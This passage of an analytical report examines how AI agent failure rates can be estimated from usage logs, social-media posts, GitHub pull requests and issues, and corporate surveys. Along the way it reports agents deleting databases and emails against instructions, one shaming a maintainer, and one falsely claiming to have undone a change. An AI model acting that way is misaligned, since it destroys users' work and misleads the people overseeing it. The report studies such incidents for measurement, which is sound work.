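Companies also choose which of their records to publish research on, and they have often left out business customers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is a regularly updated series, and its October edition includes data through September 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced the analysis tool that outside researchers later used in the pilot.

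| Study | Use covered | Use left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1.5 million conversations | Consumer ChatGPT plans | All other plans |
| OpenAI, *Signals*, October 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise accounts and Codex |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT, on personal and business accounts and among OpenAI staff | Agents that customers build on OpenAI's API |
| *Clio*, December 2024 | Individual use of Claude | Team, Enterprise and all API customers |
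| Anthropic, June 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Third-party editors, development kits and single-prompt automated runs |
| Anthropic, outside researchers' pilot, 2026 | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out Codex and the enterprise and education products understates total use at work. The company publishes a separate series, Enterprise Signals, on adoption across industries and business functions.

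The loss of data from excluding business accounts is especially large for agents. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of active users on business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal accounts.

Studies of coding agents have a similar gap. Anthropic excluded the use of Claude Code inside other software, partly because it cannot see those sessions from end to end, and it says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. An unattended overnight job that works through a queue of refunds would be excluded. In the pilot, METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

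A large sample cannot make up for these exclusions. With nearly a million tool calls, the February study has a 95% confidence interval narrower than half a percentage point around each industry's share, but that interval reflects only the random error in sampling calls from Anthropic's API. Ten million calls would narrow the interval but would still include no calls to open-weight models that people run on their own servers.

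### A real denominator

Usage records have gaps, but they contain the measure of exposure that the catalogues lack. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code, for example, covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used Claude to classify each transcript by whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. They set aside the 7.7% with no clear goal. They also defined a stricter measure, verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or saved changes that match the work.

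They then compared users by how well each seemed to understand the task, adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation.

| User's apparent expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Failed outright |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 23% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% | 8–9% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting sessions with at least partial success. Incident catalogues cannot provide this comparison because they leave out the sessions that went well.

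The failure rate also depends heavily on the definition of failure. For users at the intermediate level or above, 8–9% of sessions failed outright, but 67–72% fell short of verified success. Counting half-finished jobs as failures, without requiring a passing test for every success, would give a rate between the two. A typical session has about four exchanges between the user and Claude and may cover several assignments, so it is not quite equivalent to a run.

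A task that looks successful in a transcript may still have failed in practice, and Anthropic says it cannot observe whether anyone went on to use the code. The problem is probably worse for the retailer. In the lamp case, the refund tool reports that the payment went through, the agent sends its email, and the customer, who has just received an extra $60, thanks the agent. The June study counts a user's explicit approval as evidence of success. If Anthropic applied the same method to refunds, it would have a reliable count of the agent's work but would probably record this failure as a success.

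A consistent method can still help track change. In the February study, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both figures cover only employees of an AI company, and their tasks may have changed over those months. But the measurement does not depend on anyone deciding to report a failure, so a change in public attention could not have produced the trend.

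### Who can see the wrong refund

Anthropic observes that data on real-world interactions with AI "is concentrated in a handful of labs". The companies that use the agents each hold part of the data on what happened after those interactions.

The retailer is best placed to find the lamp refund because it has the order, the stock count and the payment. It could also calculate a failure rate by checking every refund from October, but only for its own agent.

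Perhaps the retailer bought the agent from a company that sells customer-service software. That vendor could compare runs across hundreds of retailers and might notice that refunds go wrong whenever an order contains two identical items. But it would not normally see the retailers' accounts, so it would depend on them to report which refunds were wrong. Some vendors may not keep the text either, since Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their business customers. Other vendors will hold records that the model developer does not. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, says that its customers' data will stay with Cognition under Anthropic's new safeguards.

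Firms that sell monitoring software can log what an agent does whichever model it runs on, including a model on the retailer's own machines, so they have a view across providers that no model developer has. But they see only the companies that pay for monitoring, which may be more careful than the rest. Their logs would show only a $120 refund executed without an error, unless the retailer had also connected its stock records.

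To work out why the customer got $120, an investigator would need the retailer's accounts to show that the amount was wrong, the vendor's log to show what the agent read, and the original request to show what text the model received. All three records would also need to carry the same label for the run. Anthropic says that linking requests into sessions without compromising privacy is an important area for research across the industry.

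## User posts and public code, and the weight of coding agents

A user who watches an agent work can often recognise a failure that would look like ordinary traffic to the model developer. Some users publish what they saw, as screenshots on social media or complaints to the team that maintains the software. The changes that coding agents propose to public software projects are also visible to anyone. Researchers can collect these posts and proposed changes without asking a company for access. Most of this material concerns software, so it is hard to tell whether coding agents fail more often than other agents, or whether people use them more and notice their failures more easily.

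### Screenshots on X

In July 2025, a Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. News of the deletion first appeared on X, and the attention forced Replit to update its agent, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The failure was easy to report because the data was visibly gone and the user was free to say so in public. An engineer at a bank who lost a database in the same way would probably have needed permission to post about it.

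The three researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, looked for more posts of this kind. They were interested in "scheming", by which they mean an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only unintended, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

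| Stage | Number left |
|---|---:|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Unique incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To score 5, a post had to show clear evidence of unintended or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible than a worrying one. Most incidents, 516 of the 698, scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the case that scored 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post that shamed him by name.

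The 698 incidents are a narrow selection of failures. The researchers told Claude to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and to score any post without a transcript zero. The retailer's agent that refunded $120 instead of $60 would fail both tests, since it made an ordinary mistake and the customer never saw its tool calls. The total also includes some incidents involving chatbots that were not acting as agents, such as xAI's Grok making up payment confirmations.

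To check the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts by hand, and the researchers then had nine language models grade the same posts. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, so the model seems able to apply the scoring rules about as well as a person.

However, the 52 posts were a much easier test than the real task. The researchers chose them to include examples of each behaviour, whereas in the full set Claude passed only about one post in 205. Real cases are so rare that if Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 it passed would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. The researchers also picked Claude Opus 4.6 because it did best on those same posts, so 0.77 probably overstates its performance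 slightly.

Merging duplicates was also difficult. In one incident, an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop. That incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software grouped similar posts, and every group of three or more was then reviewed. The paper calls this review manual, although it lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

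The review counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents. One from October describes the deletion of a production database during a code freeze, and one from December also reports a production database deletion. Two more describe a codebase that Replit's agent wiped during a test run, and the last is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The five posts may therefore describe only two distinct Replit failures. The database deletion also closely matches the one from July, three months before the study period began. A few extra incidents hardly change the total of 698, but the example shows that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them, which may be long after they happened.

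### Who posts and who does not

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that X's users lean towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so posts there may over-represent coding agents and under-represent AI use in healthcare, education and government. They also expect many failures to go unreported, because company developers must keep their work confidential and less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual.

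The requirement for a transcript strengthens this skew. A developer running a coding agent can see its messages and commands on her screen and take a screenshot in seconds. When an insurer's agent misreads a policy, the claimant sees only a letter refusing the claim. A clerk at the insurer might be able to open the agent's log, but it would contain a customer's private details. Neither is likely to post the evidence the study needs.

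The researchers also compared their results with the AI Incident Database, which they say captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found. This is plausible, since few of these failures would interest a journalist. But the paper gives no number or matched list, so readers cannot use the comparison to calculate the database's reporting probability. Part of the gap comes from different inclusion rules. The database covers harms and near harms, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harms in their collection as limited, minor or easy to reverse. Their study includes a case in which Claude removed adult content from a user's configuration file without telling her, but a database editor could reasonably leave it out.

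### The fivefold rise

The study's most striking result is a 4.9-fold increase in the number of incidents the researchers found, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Random variation is very unlikely to explain a change this large.

The researchers considered whether people had just started posting more about AI misbehaving. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold, both much more slowly than the incidents. A statistical model of the daily incident counts gave growth of about 47% a month. The growth remained significant when the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, although their rounded coefficient implies a lower rate of roughly 27% a month.

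These comparisons make it unlikely that general talk about AI accounts for the whole rise. But they do not control for agent use, which was growing quickly. Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. When announcing a $30 billion funding round, it also reported that weekly active users had doubled since 1 January.

If agent use had doubled every six and a half weeks throughout the study, it would have grown about sixfold between the middle of the first 32 days and the middle of the last 32, which is more than incidents grew. Growth in use could therefore plausibly explain the entire increase, although nobody has shown that use grew this fast over the whole period, or that use of other companies' agents grew as fast as use of Claude Code. OpenClaw came out only in November 2025, so an incident like the email deletion could hardly have happened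 at the start of the study.

The table shows what the 4.9-fold rise would imply under different assumptions. The growth figures in the first two columns are invented, and "failure" here means the kind of behaviour the researchers counted.

| Growth in agent runs | Growth in reporting probability | Implied change in failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 4.9 times as high |
| 2-fold | None | 2.5 times as high |
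| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | Unchanged |
| 6-fold | None | 18% lower |

The share of screened posts that contained credible evidence rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, but this does not establish that agents became more likely to misbehave. Agents may have been behaving worse, but reporting may well have changed too. Users may have been moving from chatbots to agents, whose screenshots more often show an action that a grader can assess. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could each have contributed, and that their method cannot reliably track how inclined models are to scheme. The rise is still a good reason for model developers to check their own records, where they can calculate incidents relative to use.

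### Proposed changes to public code

Unlike social media, public software projects provide a record of coding agents' successes as well as their failures. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, an agent can submit a change to a project as a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge into the code or reject. Many researchers use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects.

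Maintainers reject pull requests for many reasons, some unrelated to the quality of the agent's work, so the rejection rate is not a reliable measure of how often agents fail. For instance, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 3,225 pull requests in which one of four agents tried to fix a fault, and found that maintainers had rejected 1,497 of them, or 46%.

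In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests by five agents, all from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. They excluded those without a comment from a person, which left 9,799. Maintainers had rejected 3,620 of these (37%), and the researchers read a sample of 353 rejected pull requests to find out why.

| Reason for rejection | Sampled pull requests | Share |
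|---|---:|---:|
| Clear agent failure, such as code that failed its tests | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or a change that another had replaced | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

The sample has almost the same mix of agents as the full set of rejected pull requests, so it can support a rough estimate. Agents failed in about 13% of all 9,799 pull requests if only the clear cases were agent failures, and in about 25% if every unexplained rejection was one too. Both figures are well below the 37% obtained by counting every rejection as a failure. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises another study that also found many rejections due to duplicates and to reviewers abandoning the request, alongside failed builds and tests.

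Acceptance is not a perfect measure of success either. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that a reviewer had changed the code before merging in 7.7% of them. Counting these as failures would add about five percentage points to both estimates. That count may be too strict, since the reviewers were mostly fixing missing tests, settings or matters of project style. But maintainers may also have merged some faulty code without noticing.

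These estimates are much closer to a failure rate than anything in the incident catalogues, but they cover a small part of what coding agents do. They leave out agent work that developers abandon before opening a pull request, and may miss work that developers do with an agent but submit under their own names. Claude Code accounts for only 213 of the 9,799 pull requests, or 2.2%, compared with 41% for OpenAI's Codex.

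Private code is missing altogether. If an agent breaks a bank's payment software, the change, the failed tests and the reviewer's comments stay inside the bank. Peralta and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for proprietary code or for smaller projects, where review works differently. The direction of the difference is unclear. A bank may check changes more strictly and so reject more of them, but its engineers may give an agent better instructions than a stranger would.

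### Complaints about coding tools

Issue trackers, the public pages where users report software problems, include reports about some of this private work. A developer can complain there about what Claude Code did to her company's project without publishing the project.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use, and this left 789 candidates. Three people reviewed them and confirmed 547.

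In one typical report, a developer told Claude to add new code to a live web service without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change when it had not. Separately, it added a software library without checking whether it was compatible with the service, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

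The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. The share among all coding-agent failures could be much lower, because few people write up a small error that they fixed in a minute, and the researchers removed software bugs that had no operational impact. If agents had also caused 10,000 minor failures that nobody reported, including them would lower the share to about 3%.

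Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the failures, but that share isn't enough to answer the paper's question of which tasks are "most susceptible" to them. Developers may use agents more for these tasks than for others, and an issue tracker doesn't record successful runs.

Many reports also leave out the user's exact instructions, sometimes for privacy. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent disobeyed a clear instruction or misread a vague one. In some cases, the tracker shows that a failure occurred in private code but doesn't include enough detail to explain it.

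### Over-represented, or used more?

Both GitHub studies contain nothing but coding, because the researchers chose coding tools. Anyone who pooled them with posts from X would find that coding agents dominate the record, whatever was happening in hospitals or insurance offices. A fairer test needs a source that could include any kind of agent, and it needs to compare coding's share of the failures with its share of use. This comparison is the representation ratio:

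**representation ratio = share of recorded failures ÷ share of use**

A group with a ratio above 1 appears in the record more often than expected from its use alone, and a group with a ratio below 1 appears less often.

In the best-known estimate of coding's share of agent use, Anthropic found that coding accounted for nearly 50% of tool calls on its API, with no other field above a few percent. The press reported this as a finding about where agents exist, as in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But if coding runs involve more tool calls than other runs, coding's share of calls overstates its share of runs, and the difference can be large enough to reverse the ratio of coding to other uses.

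Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding run takes 60 calls, every other run takes 4, and half of 480,000 calls are for coding.

| | Coding | Everything else | Coding's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool calls | 240,000 | 240,000 | 50% |
| Calls per run | 60 | 4 | |
| Runs | 4,000 | 60,000 | 6.25% |

If 40% of the failures in a catalogue involve coding agents, coding is slightly under-represented relative to its share of calls (a representation ratio of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8) but heavily over-represented relative to its share of runs (40 ÷ 6.25, or 6.4). Coding would be over-represented by runs even if the difference in calls per run were much smaller. With coding at half of all calls, the ratio by runs exceeds 1 whenever a coding run uses more than one and a half times as many calls as other runs.

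Which of the two measures to use depends on how agents fail. If every call has the same small risk of ruining the run, long runs fail more often, and coding produces about half of all failures. A catalogue that is 40% coding would then mean that a coding failure is only two thirds as likely to be recorded as any other failure. If every run is equally likely to fail, regardless of its length, coding produces only 6.25% of failures, and the same catalogue would mean that a coding failure is ten times as likely to be recorded as any other.

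The truth is probably somewhere in between. A longer run gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, but also to notice them through testing and correct them. To find out, a model developer would have to link calls into runs and measure how often runs of different lengths fail, but Anthropic cannot reliably link the calls on its API.

The numerator is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues tag each record in their registry of agent incidents with one or more of twelve system types, including coding agents. Counting those tags would give a rough share for coding agents, but the shares for all types could add up to more than 100% because a record can have several tags. The coding share would also partly reflect which products security researchers chose to test.

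Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report how many of their 698 incidents involved coding. Their paper tabulates 26 distinct examples, of which about 12 clearly involve a coding agent or changes to code. However, they chose those examples to illustrate different behaviours, so this is weak evidence about the other 672. They attribute the mostly modest harms in their collection to today's agents working mainly with code, data and software infrastructure. That may be true, but a sample of posts from technology professionals would make agents appear to work mainly in these areas even if they did not.

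### Why coding failures are easier to find

Even without a reliable ratio, a coding failure is probably more likely to become public than a comparable failure elsewhere, partly because code is unusually easy to check. Anthropic points out that people can run software and see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

Easy checking helps people detect failures, but it does not guarantee that they report them. A developer whose tests fail usually asks the agent to try again and tells nobody, so few of the failures that developers notice are published. Some do become public because developers already work in the open, with an issue tracker for the tool and often an audience of other developers who want to hear about it. A nurse whose scheduling agent double-booked a clinic would more likely tell her manager or the IT desk.

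Developers can also explain what went wrong. The user whose web service crashed could name the configuration file, the library and the error message, and could see that the agent had not undone its change as it claimed. This is enough for a researcher to classify the failure. A shop owner with the same problem might only say that the website had gone down, and many people would not suspect the agent.

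The issue-tracker study gives some idea of how much visibility affects what users report. Of its 547 failures, 134 involved agents permanently deleting data, code or files without authorisation, while only two involved agents buying more computing capacity than a task needed. The people who filed these reports used similar tools, had similar skills and could complain in the same place, so those advantages cannot explain the difference. Either agents overspend far less often than they delete things, or users seldom notice the overspending.

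One of the two cases suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month without any warning. The developer found out six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for something that Al Hasan and Biswas say should have cost about $30. If the agent had overspent by $5 a month, the developer might never have noticed.

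*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 confirmed "silent failures", security weaknesses in agents' work that the usual tests did not reveal. Researchers found these by looking for them, but a developer who relied on the tests would have had no reason to complain. If developers miss this many problems despite having automatic tests, people in fields without such tests are likely to miss more.

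This evidence suggests that people notice failures when they are visible, and that which of those the public hears about depends on skill and openness. Coding agents' failures are more likely to be both noticed and made public, but mainly when they are dramatic. The public record therefore probably underrepresents small coding errors, and quiet errors in other kinds of work even more.

Anthropic's study gives examples of that other work, including agents on the company's API that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent business messages, retrieved patients' medical records, and sorted customer service requests. Their most likely failures leave little visible evidence for users to post. If an agent leaves an old allergy out of a patient's records, the doctor sees a page that looks complete. If an agent sends a complaint to the wrong queue, the customer notices only a slow reply.

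Failures by omission are especially hard to see. When the OpenClaw agent deleted its user's emails, 112 posts about it reached the final stage of the study on X. But if an email-monitoring agent overlooks an urgent message from a supplier, nothing on screen shows the mistake. The company may not learn of the message until the supplier calls a week later, and the employee who takes the call may assume that a colleague forgot to answer.

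## Surveys of organisations that run agents

Surveys can capture failures that never became public, including those inside banks, hospitals and insurers, without researchers needing access to the firms' records. For example, a clerk who corrects an agent's mistake may tell her manager, but she is unlikely to post about it, and no catalogue will list it. Her manager can still count it when answering a confidential questionnaire.

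IBM (2026) worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. The executives reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents at their organisations in the previous year. If each executive answered for a different organisation, the total is about 108,000 incidents, compared with 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry.

IBM counted any unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction, so the retailer's $120 refund for a $60 lamp would count once the accounts team fixed it. The executives rated 17% of the incidents, or about nine a year for the average organisation, as high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. The other 45 took less time, and few would have interested a journalist or a security researcher.

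### What each survey counted

Most surveys ask whether an organisation had any incidents, not how many. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's researchers analysed the answers.

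Agents did not necessarily cause these incidents, though news reports and vendors sometimes treat agents as the cause. The Alliance calls the incidents "AI agent-related", and Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes them as security incidents "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". If a thief copied customer files with an agent's stolen password, the incident would involve an agent even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

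AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 88.4% of respondents saying their organisations had at least one "security breach due to AI agents" in the past 12 months. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, had Osterman Research survey 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI at organisations in finance, healthcare or government.

In October 2026, IBM published another survey, in which the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Eighty percent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior executives in the past year.

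| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Result for the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Incidents related to an AI agent | 65% had at least one |
| AvePoint, 2026 | AvePoint | 750 people in finance, healthcare and government | Seven kinds of "breach" due to agents | 88.4% had at least one |
| IBM, January to April 2026 | IBM | 2,000 technology executives in 19 industries | Anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct | Average of 54 |
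| IBM, September 2026 | IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | AI-related incidents that reached senior leaders | 80% had at least one |

The 80% figure is the least informative about agents. IBM's definition of an incident includes agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches, and only 35% of the executives said their organisations were running agents in production. Even if all of that 35% reported an incident, another 45% of respondents reported one without running agents in production, and they make up more than half of the 80%. A few of them may have been testing agents or have already withdrawn them, but many of the incidents probably involved other kinds of AI.

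The 80% figure also depends on how readily staff report problems to executives. In the survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Such a board may hear about an error that another company would leave to its IT department. Market Business News cautions that the survey records what executives reported, without any independent audit of failures.

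AvePoint's 88.4% owes much to the length of its list. AvePoint gives these figures for the seven kinds of breach:

| Kind of breach | Organisations |
|---|---:|
| Agents exposed or retained sensitive data | 50.1% |
| Malicious or untrusted inputs manipulated agents | 49.6% |
| Agents took unauthorised actions | 34.1% |
| Someone created or misused unauthorised agent identities | 30.1% |
| A compromised supplier affected agents' behaviour | 21.9% |
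| The organisation lost control of agents or workflows | 20.1% |
| Poor logging hindered an investigation | 7.1% |

The percentages add up to 213, so the average organisation reported about two of the seven listed problems. A shorter list would have produced a lower headline figure. Unauthorised actions and loss of control come closest to an agent failing on its own, and between 34% and 54% of organisations reported at least one of the two, depending on how many reported both. Poor logging is a weakness in the organisation's records and need not involve any mistake by an agent.

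Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an incident. In the Alliance's survey, nobody who reported an incident said it had no material impact, and 61% reported data exposure. This suggests that respondents counted events that hurt the business but left out small errors, such as a wrong email that a colleague corrected. IBM's average of 54 includes these small corrections, which is probably one reason it is so high.

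Survey respondents may not agree on what an agent is. In an earlier survey with Strata, an identity-software company, the Cloud Security Alliance said that answers about how many agents organisations had deployed showed confusion over the term. One respondent might count every automated workflow, while another counts only systems that plan their own steps.

### Who answers and who pays

Even two surveys by one organisation can disagree. Five days before announcing its 65% figure, the Cloud Security Alliance published results from a survey for Zenity, another agent-security company, in which 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. A random sample of 418 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 18-point gap is probably due at least partly to differences in the questions, the respondents or both.

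None of these surveys appears to have used a random sample of all organisations. AvePoint's sample divides almost exactly into thirds by industry and by region, and slightly less evenly by size of organisation. Real economies do not divide this way, so the researchers almost certainly filled quotas. Survey companies commonly fill quotas from online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires for a reward. Quotas ensure that enough hospitals and banks take part, but the hospitals that answer may still differ from those that do not.

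Differences in willingness to answer can change a survey's result substantially. Suppose 48% of organisations had an incident, and those organisations were twice as likely as the rest to complete the questionnaire because the subject was on their minds. The survey would report a rate of 65%. It could instead underestimate the rate if security staff avoided the survey because a lawyer had told them not to discuss an incident.

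Some surveys include only firms that already use agents. IT Brew describes one by Kore.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, of more than 400 IT leaders who were all actively running agents. This restriction makes sense for studying agent failures, since only firms with agents can have them, but it means the results don't apply to all businesses. If a fifth of firms ran agents and 65% of those had an incident, 13% of all firms would have had one. Such a survey would also miss firms that tried agents and gave them up.

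Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measure. AvePoint's article for security chiefs cites the 88.4% figure, then discusses AgentPulse, its product for managing agents. Token Security helps customers find agents they did not know they had, and its survey asked whether organisations had found any (82% had). IBM sells AI governance software and consulting. Sponsors have good reason to ask about problems they can fix, though this does not mean that respondents lied or that the researchers altered the answers.

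Surveys run by security companies leave out ordinary mistakes, because the companies ask about leaked data and stolen permissions, and they ask the people who handle those problems. A security manager at an insurer would probably know if an agent had exposed customers' medical records. She might never hear that the claims agent had underpaid someone by $180, because a claims supervisor would deal with it.

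Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In AvePoint's survey, 37.9% of organisations said they had cancelled their rollout of agents and removed all such tools. Yet respondents estimated that, on average, 46.9% of employees relied on agents at least weekly. If nobody used agents in the organisations that had removed them, the average in the others would have to be about 76%, which seems implausibly high. It is more likely that many respondents said they had cancelled their rollout because they had cancelled a single project.

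### Failures that respondents do not know about

A respondent can report only failures that somebody in the organisation noticed, attributed to an agent and passed on. The survey results suggest that organisations' knowledge of their agents is poor. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token Security, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered one they had not known about in the past year. The full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 59% monitored their agents only periodically.

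The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. A manager in that position could easily blame an employee for an agent's error. In Kore.ai's survey, 70% of IT leaders believed that they lacked proper visibility into their agents and could not identify failures.

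Poor monitoring can make an organisation look safer than one with better checks. Suppose two firms each have ten agent failures in a year, and a survey asks whether they noticed any. A firm with a 50% chance of noticing each failure is almost certain to notice at least one and answer "yes". If the other firm has only a 5% chance of noticing each failure, its chance of answering "yes" is 40%.

AvePoint treats it as a paradox that respondents reported both high confidence and frequent incidents. Among those who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data, 72% reported an incident involving unauthorised access by AI, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident". The more confident group may have had better controls, or it may have looked less carefully for incidents. The survey did not independently check either group's incidents, so it cannot separate the two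 explanations.

### From "at least one incident" to a rate

The 65% would not be a failure rate even with perfect detection and a fair sample, because an organisation with one incident counts the same as one with a thousand, and the figure is not adjusted for how much work the agents did.

Turning it into an average requires an assumption about how incidents are spread. The simplest is that they happen independently and that every firm expects the same number, *m*, in a year. The chance that a firm has none is then e^(−*m*), which gives:

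**share with at least one incident = 1 − e^(−*m*)**

A share of 65% gives *m* = −ln(0.35), or about 1.05 incidents per firm, and AvePoint's 88.4% would give about 2.15. Calculating incidents per run requires dividing by the number of runs, which none of these surveys reports. The table does this division for 1.05 incidents a year and for IBM's average of 54.

| Runs per firm in a year | With 1.05 incidents | With 54 incidents |
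|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | One in 950 runs | One in 19 runs |
| 100,000 | One in 95,000 runs | One in 1,900 runs |
| 1,000,000 | One in 950,000 runs | One in 19,000 runs |

A range this wide is of little use to an insurer pricing cover for agents. The figures are also rates of reported incidents, not of failed runs.

The assumption that every firm has the same expected number of incidents is almost certainly wrong, because firms differ in how many agents they run and what those agents do. Unequal risks push the true average above 1.05. As an extreme case, suppose that of 100 firms, 35 have no incidents, 64 have one each and the last has 5,336. The share with at least one is still 65%, but the average is 54. The 65% and IBM's 54 could both be accurate, even if the two surveys had used the same definition. Without further assumptions, the 65% shows only that the average is at least 0.65.

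The share of firms with at least one incident is also a poor measure of change, because it can rise when firms run more agents even if each agent is as reliable as before. IBM's technology executives expected to have 38% more agents by 2027. If incidents grew in proportion, the average per firm would rise from 1.05 to 1.45, and the share of firms with at least one would rise from 65% to about 77%.

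IBM's June results come closer to allowing for exposure. Organisations that built controls into their AI systems deployed 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance, and had 25% fewer incidents. If both comparisons are per organisation, they had about one twenty-first as many incidents per agent. Better controls may explain much of this difference. But IBM counted only occurrences that required human correction, so it would not have counted a bad action that software reversed automatically. Agents with built-in controls could therefore fail as often as the others and still produce fewer incidents.

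### Adding a question to an official survey

Government statisticians already have a better way to choose respondents. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau draws a random sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its register of employers. Groups of these businesses answer questions every two weeks, including whether they use AI. Because the bureau selects the businesses, the sample isn't limited to those that volunteered to discuss agent security.

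The bureau also knows each firm's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being sampled. If the bureau samples one in 50 small retailers, each sampled retailer's answer can represent 50 retailers. Some firms will not reply, but the register lists their size and industry, so the statisticians can at least partly adjust for the missing replies.

The survey's regular AI questions cover use but not failure, so a retailer whose agent refunded the wrong amount all month would give the same answer as one whose agent made no mistakes. The bureau could ask firms that run agents whether, in the past two weeks, anyone had to correct or undo something an agent did.

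Asking about two weeks instead of a year would make even a yes-or-no answer more informative. Over a year, nearly all firms would say "yes", whether they average 54 incidents or 540. Over two weeks, about 87% of firms would say "yes" if the average were 54 a year, but only 4% if it were 1.05. With replies from 1,000 randomly chosen firms that run agents, the margin of error around that 4% would be about one percentage point. People are also more likely to remember recent corrections.

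These percentages again assume that every firm has the same average, so the bureau would do better to ask for the number of corrections. It could then calculate a national total and break it down by industry and firm size. If it also asked how many tasks the agents had attempted, it could calculate the rate of corrected failures. For example, if the weighted answers totalled 100,000 corrections in 20 million tasks, the rate would be 0.5%.

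Many firms would have to estimate how many tasks their agents had done, and a small business might not know. An insurer that had never noticed its agent had underpaid claims would truthfully report no corrections. Somebody would have to check a sample of the agents' runs to find those errors, and could start with the firms in the survey.

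## Published case studies and the projects they leave out

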